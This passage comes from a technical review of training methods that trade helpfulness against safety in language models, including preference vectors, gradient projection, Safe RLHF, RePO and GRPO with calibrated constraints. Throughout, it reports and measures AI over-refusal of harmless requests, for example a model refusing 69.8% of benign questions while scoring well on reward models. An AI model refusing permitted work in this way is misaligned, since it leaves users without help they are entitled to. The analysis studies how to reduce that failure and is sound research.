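Merging models avoids this repetition. In rewarded soups, developers train one model for each reward and then average the models' parameters in whatever proportions they want. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), Liang, Hsu and colleagues train two models for each preference, one in the desired direction and one in the opposite direction. The difference between their parameters is a preference vector. The final model is

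$$
\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_H(\theta_{H+}-\theta_{H-})+\eta_S(\theta_{S+}-\theta_{S-}),
$$

where the subscripts $H$ and $S$ stand for helpfulness and safety. Changing $\eta_H$ or $\eta_S$ takes seconds and requires no further training.

Liang and colleagues trained the four models with DPO, which took 4 hours on eight H100 processors for an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Rewarded soups took 31 hours. The model with preference vectors refused 10.1% of a set of harmless factual questions, while rewarded soups refused 18.9%. Two simpler DPO methods took an hour each and refused under 7% of the questions, but they were much less safe.

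When the researchers made the vectors with PPO instead of DPO, the refusal rate on harmless questions jumped to 69.8%, yet their preference models' scores rose from 2.00 to 2.47 for helpfulness and from 3.25 to 5.93 for harmlessness. A model can therefore have a high average helpfulness score while refusing most harmless questions. This is a reason to be cautious about results that rely on reward-model scores alone, including those for GD²PO.

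Adding more vectors also causes interference. When Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and counselling to a smaller model, its helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01, though it stayed above the base model's 0.25.

### Conflicting gradients

Other methods keep the objectives separate until they have become gradients. In the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), the update is the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length:

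$$
\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\ \|\alpha g_H+(1-\alpha)g_S\|^2.
$$

If the result is not zero, a small enough step along it improves both objectives. If it is zero, no direction improves both.

MGDA gives less weight to longer gradients, which can slow progress on the objective with more room to improve. For example, if $g_H=(1,0)$ and $g_S=(0,3)$, the update is $(0.9,0.3)$, which improves both objectives at the same rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues first divide each gradient by its length, so safety improves three times as fast as helpfulness. To save memory, they calculate the weights from the last layer only. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their method scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. Neither method came close to the extreme scores of single-reward training. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) adapts the approach to DPO.

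SAVeR² instead removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning. Other methods use similar projections but protect different things. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) corrects the gradient of a user's task so that it doesn't undo safety training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the task and safety gradients conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, and picks at random which one to correct. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes any part of the safety gradient that overlaps with directions linked to general skills, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

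Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply a projection to GRPO. A layer of the model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$. The researchers ran general reasoning data through the original model and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix $K$. A change $\Delta$ to the weights has no effect on the layer's outputs for these inputs if $\Delta K=0$, because

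$$
(W+\Delta)K=WK.
$$

They therefore restrict the safety gradient to directions nearly orthogonal to the collected inputs. This replaces the KL penalty, which they argue pulls the policy back towards an unsafe reference model. They report that training on 40% of the PKU-SafeRLHF safety data, with no general training data, gives better safety than existing methods and almost no loss on seven tests of general ability.

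The guarantee covers only inputs like those in $K$, and it holds only approximately because the excluded directions still have small components. AdamW also rescales each parameter's step, which could move the update outside the permitted directions.

Projection is probably better at preserving mathematical ability than at preventing over-refusal, because harmless requests that look dangerous have gradients similar to those of harmful ones. Protecting the model's responses to these harmless requests requires including them in $K$, which would block much of the safety update.

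## Limiting harm by constraint

Weighted sums, products and separately normalised scores all give a model some credit for becoming safer, however safe it already is. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and train the model to be as helpful as possible within it:

$$
\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le\varepsilon.
$$

$J_R(\pi)$ is the average helpfulness of the policy's responses, $J_C(\pi)$ is their average harm, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that harm. Suppose the limit is 5%. One policy gives harmful responses 1% of the time and answers 95% of legitimate requests. Another is never harmful but answers only 60%. A safety-only reward favours the second policy. Both policies satisfy the constraint, so constrained optimisation favours the first, which is more helpful. Reducing harm from 1% to zero adds no reward, so training no longer encourages further refusals.

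### The Lagrange multiplier

Gradient training needs a single quantity to maximise. The Lagrangian provides one by charging the policy for exceeding the limit:

$$
L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.
$$

For a given policy, we first minimise $L$ over the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. If the policy's harm exceeds the limit, increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If its harm is below the limit, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the policy's helpfulness. Maximising this minimum over all policies therefore rules out those that break the limit and ranks the rest by helpfulness, which is the original problem.

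Under mild conditions, including that some policy stays strictly below the limit, the order of the two steps can be reversed. The developer can find the best policy for each $\lambda$, then look for the $\lambda$ that minimises the result. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work this out for an objective with a KL penalty. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ follows the same exponential formula as before, with helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm as the reward. If $g(\lambda)$ is the value of the Lagrangian at that policy, its slope is

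$$
g'(\lambda)=\varepsilon-J_C(\pi_\lambda).
$$

They also show that this slope never decreases as $\lambda$ grows, so a higher multiplier never leads to more harm. Moving $\lambda$ downhill in steps of size $\eta$ gives the update

$$
\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-\varepsilon)\big).
$$

The multiplier rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it. If the multiplier settles above zero, average harm equals the limit.

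### Three updates with numbers

Suppose that before training, the model responds to the question about how thieves steal cars with a refusal 10% of the time, a broad overview 50% of the time and a step-by-step guide 40% of the time. As in the earlier example, these responses have helpfulness scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0. Their harm scores, 1 minus the safety scores, are 0, 0.05 and 1. The limit on average harm is 0.10, $\beta$ is 0.1, $\eta$ is 1, and the policy reaches its optimum before each update of the multiplier.

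| Update | Multiplier in use | Guides | Overviews | Average harm | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85.5% | 14.5% | 0.863 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.054 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.6% | 99.3% | 0.056 | 0.67 |

With no penalty for harm, the policy mostly writes guides. The multiplier jumps to 0.76, which makes a guide worth only 0.24 and an overview 0.76. Harm is then below the limit, so the multiplier starts to fall and eventually settles near 0.49.

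Refusals stay below 0.1% throughout. With the same $\beta$, a safety-only reward would raise them from 10% to about 25%, and at a $\beta$ of 0.01 they would reach 97%.

At the final multiplier, about 5% of the responses are guides to stealing cars. The method allows harm up to the developer's limit if that makes the model more helpful.

If the limit is too strict, the model goes back to refusing. The overview has a harm score of 0.05, so under a limit of 0.02 the model would have to refuse at least 60% of the time. The refusal rate therefore depends on the harm scores given to careful answers as well as on the limit.

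In practice, the policy usually takes only one step between multiplier updates, so it lags behind and the multiplier can overshoot or oscillate.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that gave harmful responses to about half of their evaluation prompts.

Crowdworkers judged harm and helpfulness separately. They first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. A detailed explanation of how to become a serial killer could therefore rank higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness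 and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the safety judgments trained the cost model. For a pair of responses whose costs are $C_1$ (the more harmful) and $C_2$, the cost model minimises

$$
-\log\sigma(C_1-C_2)-\log\sigma(s_1C_1)-\log\sigma(s_2C_2),
$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The first term teaches the model which response is worse. The others fix the boundary between harmless and harmful at zero, which makes zero a meaningful place to set a limit.

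Dai and colleagues trained the policy with PPO. They calculated one advantage for helpfulness, $A_R$, and one for cost, $A_C$, and combined them as

$$
A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}.
$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier. At $\lambda=1$ the two advantages have equal weight, and at $\lambda=4$ cost has 80% of it. The multiplier itself changes on a logarithmic scale:

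$$
\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C-\varepsilon).
$$

Here $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost and $\alpha$ is a step size. For example, if $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, the multiplier rises to about 1.05. The multiplier can approach zero but never reach it. Training also included a KL penalty and continued imitation of ordinary instruction data, which both help preserve general behaviour.

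The team ran the whole process three times, each time generating new responses, collecting new labels and training new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

Human reviewers found that harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In pairwise comparisons by people, the final model's Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points. By the third round, most responses were already safe, and training mainly raised helpfulness while keeping harm low, as intended. The evaluation measured helpfulness through preferences and didn't include a refusal rate on harmless prompts, so it provides only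 indirect evidence about over-refusal.

Dai and colleagues also trained policies with a fixed penalty, using the reward $R-\nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and values of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

In theory, a fixed penalty equal to the final multiplier has the same best policy as the constrained problem. A search over more values might therefore have found a fixed penalty that worked as well, although training may not reach that best policy. Han later tested this on a small vision-language model. Holding the multiplier at 2, near its peak in a constrained run, gave a harmful response rate of 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the constrained run's 7.6%. Holding it at 1.42, its final value in that run, gave 12.0%, about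 the same as training without a limit. A moving multiplier mainly saves the developer from searching for the penalty weight, and in short runs its earlier values matter as well as its final one.

### When very safe answers offset harmful ones

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the response with a cost of 5 is harmful. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the limit on average cost made it no safer.

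This problem can also encourage over-refusal. While the multiplier is above zero, a response earns credit for a lower cost even if it is already safe. If a refusal has a cost of −10 and a careful answer has a cost of −1, a multiplier of 0.5 gives the refusal 4.5 more points than the answer. The refusal also creates room under the limit for a harmful response elsewhere.

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) counts only costs above zero:

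$$
J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big].
$$

Peng and colleagues divide each batch by the sign of the cost. They train on safe responses with the helpfulness advantage alone, and on unsafe ones with the combination of advantages used in Safe RLHF. A refusal and a careful answer that both have a cost below zero are therefore compared only on helpfulness.

The table shows the percentage of safe responses according to the cost model and according to GPT-4, which judged responses to a different set of prompts. The last column shows the change in the average score from the helpfulness model.

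| Model | Training | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0 | 23.7 | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
| | RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6 | 22.0 | – |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| | RePO | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

RePO did better on every measure. The cost and helpfulness models also guided the training, so GPT-4's judgments are better evidence of safety. The Alpaca comparison uses a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released, so the Llama comparison is fairer.

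RePO's $\lambda$ isn't a true Lagrange multiplier, because it can only increase, up to a cap. The penalty affects only responses with a cost above zero, so this is harmless if the cost model is accurate. But if the cost model wrongly assigns positive costs to careful answers on some topic, the growing penalty would push the policy towards refusing.

Restricting harm scores to between 0 and 1 also reduces safety compensation, because no response can score below zero. With a limit of 10% on the average score, it takes nine perfectly safe responses to offset one that scores 1. If every score is either 0 or 1, the average is the share of harmful responses. The harm can still be concentrated in one topic.

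### Adding a statistical guarantee

A trained model may meet the limit on the prompts seen in training and exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by setting aside some prompts for a final test. The test calculates an upper bound on the model's average cost:

$$
\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.
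$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost of $m$ test responses, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the required confidence. The procedure returns the model only if this bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 4, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. With 100 test responses, the upper bound is about +0.02, so the model fails. With 400 responses and the same average, the bound falls to about −0.24 and the model passes.

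To make passing more likely, training tightens the constraint by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the limit. A procedure with a true failure rate of 10% would have only about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. In single runs with stricter limits on Llama 3.2-3B, the new method met the limit at every setting, while Safe RLHF exceeded it at the two strictest.

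The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption attackers can easily violate. It also covers only the cost model's average score, so it doesn't prevent safety compensation, and a model that refuses everything could pass.

### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that moving multipliers make training unstable and guarantee the limit only on average over many training steps. They use a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit:

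$$
J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi)-\varepsilon\big).
$$

A short argument gives a bound on how far the best policy can exceed the limit. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for this objective, $v$ the amount by which it exceeds the limit, and $\pi^*$ the most helpful policy within the limit. Since $\pi^*$ pays no penalty,

$$
J_R(\hat\pi)-\lambda v\ \ge\ J_R(\pi^*).
$$

If helpfulness lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $\lambda v$ cannot exceed $R_{\max}$, so $v$ is at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$. For example, if helpfulness scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 100$, the excess $v$ is at most 0.01. The policy $\hat\pi$ is also at least as helpful as $\pi^*$.

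Pandit and colleagues instead used a moderate penalty that they chose by experiment, so this bound doesn't guarantee how closely their trained models meet the limit. The penalty also switches fully on or off as average harm crosses the limit, which could itself cause instability. Like Safe RLHF, the method limits average harm, not the harm of each response.

Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model is more relevant to over-refusal. Five responses to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. When two harmless responses differ slightly, the comparison pushes up the cost of the worse one, sometimes above zero, which counts as unsafe. The researchers also found that the cost model reacted to sensitive words. It gave a cost of 0.80 to a response that declined to explain lock picking and suggested a locksmith.

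A replacement cost model was trained on 2,500 responses labelled only as safe or unsafe. Of 1,000 responses from the policy, the old cost model marked 230 as safe. The new one marked 898 as safe, and human reviewers confirmed 842 of those. A policy trained with the old model would have had to avoid many harmless answers.

People compared the resulting policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred it 602 times to 503 for helpfulness and 677 to 455 for harmlessness, with the rest tied. The two policies were trained with different cost models and penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed. The new labels also mark any information with possible malicious uses as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which could discourage legitimate answers on dual-use topics.

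### Constraints without reinforcement learning

SafeDPO and SACPO adapt the constrained problem to DPO. In tests by Peng and colleagues, SACPO made Llama 3.2-3B more helpful than RePO did, but GPT-4 rated only 25% of the SACPO-trained model's responses safe.

A developer can also apply a multiplier at inference time, without changing the model. Chittepu and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts, generate several responses to each new prompt, and keep the one with the highest value of $R-\lambda C$. With smaller multipliers, the average cost of the chosen responses exceeded the limit, and with larger ones, the responses were less helpful than necessary. Safe RLHF still gave the best overall trade-off in their tests.

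### Interference between multipliers in GRPO

GRPO makes constraints harder to enforce because it rescales the rewards within each group. Girgis and colleagues show that this distorts the multipliers if a developer adds the scores before normalising them. Suppose $S$ is the combined reward, helpfulness minus each cost times its multiplier. After normalisation, the weight on the standardised version of cost $k$ is

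$$
\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},
$$

where $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of that cost and of the combined reward. Raising any multiplier changes $\sigma_S$, which changes the weight on everything else.

Suppose a developer limits harm and format errors. Within a group, the standard deviation is 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.5 each for harm and format errors, and the three are uncorrelated. The table shows the weights before and after the harm multiplier rises from 1 to 4.

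| Component | Harm multiplier 1 | Harm multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Harm | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Format errors | 0.68 | 0.24 |

The harm multiplier has quadrupled, but the weight on harm has risen by only 42%. The weight on format errors has fallen by almost two-thirds, although its multiplier hasn't changed. The model may then start breaking the format limit, which raises the format multiplier and reduces the other weights.

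Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising helpfulness and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. They also make the weights add up to 1, so helpfulness and the costs still compete by design, but the standard deviation of the combined reward no longer affects that competition.

The researchers tested the method in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while limiting how often it stepped on lava or ran low on battery, with a 1% limit for each. With separate normalisation, both rates rose towards the limits as the multipliers adjusted. When the researchers added the scores before normalising them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The agent was more cautious than the limits required, as a language model is when it refuses harmless requests.

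In an experiment on GSM8K, the reward favoured short solutions, with constraints on correctness and format. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 88.7% accuracy when the scores were normalised separately, compared with 73.1% when they were added first. PPO with multipliers reached 89.1%. Separate normalisation also improved smaller models and a model for planning a car's route. None of these tests involved harmful requests or refusals.

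### When group scaling cancels the multiplier

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han applies multipliers to both harm and refusal. On a prompt labelled harmful, the scorer estimates the probability $p_h$ that the response gives real help with the harmful request. On a prompt labelled harmless, it estimates the probability $p_r$ that the response refuses and the probability $p_f$ that it usefully answers the request. The reward before any penalty is

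$$
r_0=
\begin{cases}
1-p_h & \text{on harmful prompts},\\
0.65\,p_f+0.35\,(1-p_r) & \text{on harmless prompts}.
\end{cases}
$$

The constraints limit average $p_h$ on harmful prompts and average $p_r$ on harmless ones. This combines a reward with a constraint, because a safer response to a harmful prompt still earns more reward after the policy has met the limit.

The penalty turns the reward on a harmful prompt into $1-(1+\lambda)p_h$. Group normalisation cancels the constant factor $1+\lambda$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ has no effect on the advantages. For two responses with harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when $\lambda$ is 0, and 0.2 and −1.4 when it is 3. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases.

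The experimental results match the algebra. With standard GRPO, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the share of harmful responses averaged 10.2% over three runs, compared with 8.9% without a limit. The multiplier kept rising because harm stayed above the limit, but this had almost no effect on the policy.

Han tested two repairs. One leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, so a larger multiplier produces a larger update. The other uses the separate normalisation from Girgis and colleagues.

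### When the scorer's average is wrong

A scorer can rank responses correctly and still misjudge how often they are harmful. Ranking is enough for GRPO to compare the responses in a group, but the multiplier depends on the average score. If the true rate is $h$ and the scorer's average is $h+b$, the multiplier settles when $h+b=\varepsilon$, which means

$$
h=\varepsilon-b.
$$

With a limit of 10%, a scorer that overstates the rate by 4 points enforces a true limit of 6%, and one that understates it by 4 points enforces 14%. If the scorer overstates the rate enough, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier rises to its cap. If it understates the rate enough, the policy appears to meet the limit from the start, and the multiplier falls to zero.

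Han's main scorer, an unmodified four-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave harmless training responses an average refusal probability of 18%, while the true rate was 2% as measured by a separate judge model. With this 16-point gap, meeting the 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, so the refusal multiplier kept climbing, reaching 2.8 in one run. The rising multiplier pushed the policy away from refusing, even though the policy hardly ever refused harmless prompts, and left the harm limit with little effect.

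To confirm the cause, Han distorted the scores of another scorer, Jev, without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 made it larger, and both multipliers reached their cap of 10. Cubing each probability made it smaller, and both multipliers returned to zero, with harm no lower than in training without a limit. Each version gave the same result in all three runs.

The repair is a calibration map, which converts each raw score into a better estimate of the true probability without reversing the order of any two scores. About 200 labelled responses per question were enough to reduce the main scorer's average error to about one percentage point. Han applied the map only to the penalty and to the average that updates the multiplier.

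### Results with limits on both harm and refusal

Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, for 80 steps on 120 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. Both limits were 10%. The table shows averages over three runs. "Calibrated" means that the map corrected the scores in the penalty and the constraint.

| Advantages | Limits | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts refused |
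|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Normalised separately | Uncalibrated | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Normalised separately | Calibrated | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| No division by standard deviation | None | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| No division by standard deviation | Uncalibrated | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| No division by standard deviation | Calibrated | 6.1% | 4.0% |

With separate normalisation and calibrated limits, the rate of harmful responses fell from 8.9% to 4.8% and was lower in every run. On HADES, a set of attacks that hide harmful intent in images and were not used in training, the rate fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. Accuracy on MMBench, a test of general image understanding, hardly changed.

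Over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0% in the same comparison, but the figure in the paper's abstract is no more than 2%. In the table, 4.0% means four refusals per run on 100 prompts from MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look risky. The abstract's figure covers 400 prompts, apparently these 100 plus 300 safe situations from another benchmark, MSSBench, on which the models refused less than 1% of the time. Four refusals in the first group and one or two in the second would give an overall rate below 2%.

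Both figures can be correct, but the lower one also covers easier prompts, which hide most of the over-refusal. In a baseline where Han instructed the untrained model to decline harmful requests, the model refused 25% of the MOSSBench prompts but only 7.3% of all 400. The MOSSBench figure is the better measure of over-refusal on borderline requests.

The increase is still small, at fewer than three extra refused prompts per run, and the model had refused 3% of these prompts before training. A rate of 4% is well within the 10% limit, so it would not have raised the refusal multiplier. The instruction alone reduced harmful responses to 5.0%, about as low as the calibrated limits did, but it led to six times as many refusals on MOSSBench.

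In single runs with Jev as the scorer, tightening the harm limit from 20% to 10% to 5% lowered the harmful response rate from 12.0% to 7.6% to 6.5%, while over-refusal stayed at 2% or 3%. The run with the 5% limit had not yet reached that limit when training ended. When Han repeated the 10% limit with other random seeds, harm fell by about five percentage points in two of the three runs but hardly at all in the third.

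The absolute rates also depend on the judge. For one pair of runs, the main judge classified 12.7% of responses as harmful with uncalibrated limits and 7.1% with calibrated ones. A stricter judge with access to the images classified 20.8% and 12.6% as harmful. The relative improvement was similar under both judges.

When a harmless prompt is mislabelled as harmful, the method rewards only safety, like the earlier designs that choose a reward by the prompt's label. The harm multiplier then further discourages any answer the scorer rates as risky, and a refusal doesn't count towards the refusal limit.
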